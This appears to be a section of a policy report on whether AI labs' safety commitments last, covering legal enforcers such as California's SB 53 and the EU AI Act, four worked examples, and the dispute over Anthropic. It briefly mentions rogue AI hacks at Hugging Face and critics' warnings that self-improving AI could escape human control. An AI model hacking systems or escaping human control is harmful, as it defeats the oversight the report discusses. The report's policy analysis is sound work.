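### Which promises have an outside enforcer

| Promise | Outside enforcer in December 2026 | Could the lab weaken the promise by itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow its published safety framework | California; New York from January 2027 | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons |
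| Publish safety information with a new model | California | No |
| Assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models | European Commission | No |
| Tell the truth about its safety practices | California, the FTC and, at listed companies, investors | No |
| OpenAI: decide safety questions by its mission alone | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Probably not |
| Seoul and White House commitments | Nobody directly | Yes |
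| Anthropic: limits on military use | Nobody | Yes |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, about 81,000 times that maximum.

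The first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, exposed a gap. The state said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's threshold for reporting incidents (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

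A larger gap is that SB 53 can punish a lab for secretly ignoring its framework but lets the lab openly rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it did not prevent the change. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may be unable to enforce everything in the better-known policy.

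*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues for starting with a light law because AI changes so fast that early rules could entrench bad policies, and because SB 53 will produce the evidence legislators need for better ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach, and Illinois has passed a comparable law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks regardless of their own policies, so a lab that weakened its framework too far could break the law. All three labs have signed the Act's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which for Google's parent company would exceed $10 billion. However, the Commission has had this power for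 only four months, and its treatment of Facebook after the WhatsApp purchase gives little reason to expect harsh penalties.

The FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, might struggle to show that a promise to pause training affected anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription.

When Anthropic went public, investors joined the groups that might hold it to its safety commitments. Its prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Shareholders can sue if the company misleads them, for instance by claiming to follow a safety policy that it ignores. But they can recover only money they have lost, so they would get nothing if Anthropic broke a safety promise and its share price rose. They also couldn't claim to have been misled if the company had openly announced that it was dropping the promise.

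### Four commitments as a worked example

The five explanations for why older pledges lasted can be tried on four current commitments.

| Commitment | Outside enforcer | Cost of keeping it | Wording | Who controls it | Who can leave in protest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: publish safety information with each new model | California | Low | Clear, except for experimental releases | Google's management and founders | Customers |
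| Anthropic: keep its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | California and the Commission, in part | Moderate | Fairly precise | Its founders and trust | Staff |
| OpenAI: decide safety questions by its mission alone | Two attorneys general | Possibly very high | Vague | Its foundation | Staff |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Nobody | High | Fairly precise | Its founders and trust | Staff and customers |

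Google's commitment looks the most likely to last. It takes little effort to keep, and California's SB 53 now requires it. Google could still publish late by calling a release experimental, because the law does not cover a model that a company shares mainly for testing.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons also have a fairly good chance of lasting. They include software that screens what users ask and what the model answers, and Anthropic says it introduced them at reasonable cost. But they may become inadequate as models improve, so Anthropic could keep this promise and still leave people less safe.

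An attorney general has the legal power to enforce OpenAI's commitment, but the wording lets the company's directors justify releasing a risky model on safety grounds. They could sincerely argue that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay ahead of less careful competitors, and an attorney general would find that hard to disprove.

The limits on military use have already survived a severe test, but whether they last depends almost entirely on the people in charge. Employees supported Google's pledge against weapons work, but it had no enforcer and lasted less than seven years.

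Based on the older record, Anthropic's promise to pause would also have had poor odds of lasting. It was expensive and had no outside enforcer, and among the 27 older pledges, none survived when competition was the main pressure. This gives the comparison some support, but a forecast written in 2023 would have been more convincing, because it is easy to fit an explanation to a known outcome.

### Where the comparison breaks down

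The older promises were mostly about harms that a company could stop or partly repair. Elastic and Redis, for example, returned to open source after users left. But a lab could not undo the harm if it released a model that helped someone start a pandemic. Breaking safety commitments as often as companies broke promises about advertising would therefore be unacceptable, not just disappointing. The stakes also give leaders an unusual excuse for breaking a promise, since they can say that keeping it would leave the most powerful technology to somebody worse.

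AI also changes much faster than earlier technologies did. Google took eight years to start charging for shopping listings, while Anthropic issued eight versions of its safety policy in less than three years. Some of those changes were necessary, because a policy written for the chatbots of 2023 would not suit models that can use computers and work alone for hours. The number of years before a safety framework first changes is therefore a poor measure of its durability.

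Outsiders can see an advertisement as soon as it appears in an app, but they cannot see whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and sometimes the lab cannot tell either. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required subjective judgments. A company in that position could break its promise without knowing it, or persuade itself that it had kept the promise.

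Governments have pushed the labs in opposite directions. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use, while California and the European Union threatened to fine companies that neglected safety. Apple has also faced conflicting demands, but mostly from different countries.

The labs also ask for regulation more openly than most of the older companies did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Microsoft also called for a law on facial recognition, but supported a weak one in its home state. Amodei's proposal looks less self-serving in that he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing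 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Asking for a law still commits a company to little until legislators write one, and Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying lagged behind its own arguments.

### The case against Anthropic and the case for it

The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories include Nobel laureates, employees of other AI companies, people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, and at least one prominent advocate of building it faster.

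The critics accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, even though it has weakened its pledges. The older record supports part of this criticism. Companies gained good publicity from climate targets that they could later miss with few consequences, and Anthropic likewise benefited for years from its promise to pause, then removed it before keeping it required much sacrifice. The critics' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which the company explained in public, but fairer as a description of the earlier exception in a footnote.

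Amodei's defence is that the danger depends on how companies build AI, and that a careful company at the frontier can change how the others behave. He says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence, because outsiders can check it. Competitors copied Anthropic's framework, and governments later drew on such frameworks when writing laws. By this account, a voluntary promise can do lasting good even if the company that made it later retreats. Do Not Track, for example, provided a design for California's privacy signal.

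Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still far from adequate and its success encourages others to race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

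Much of this dispute depends on what the other labs would have done if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe. But outsiders may learn more about what Anthropic does, because it has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have much the same access as its employees. If Anthropic lets them publish what they find, they could show whether the company follows its policies before a leak or an accident does.
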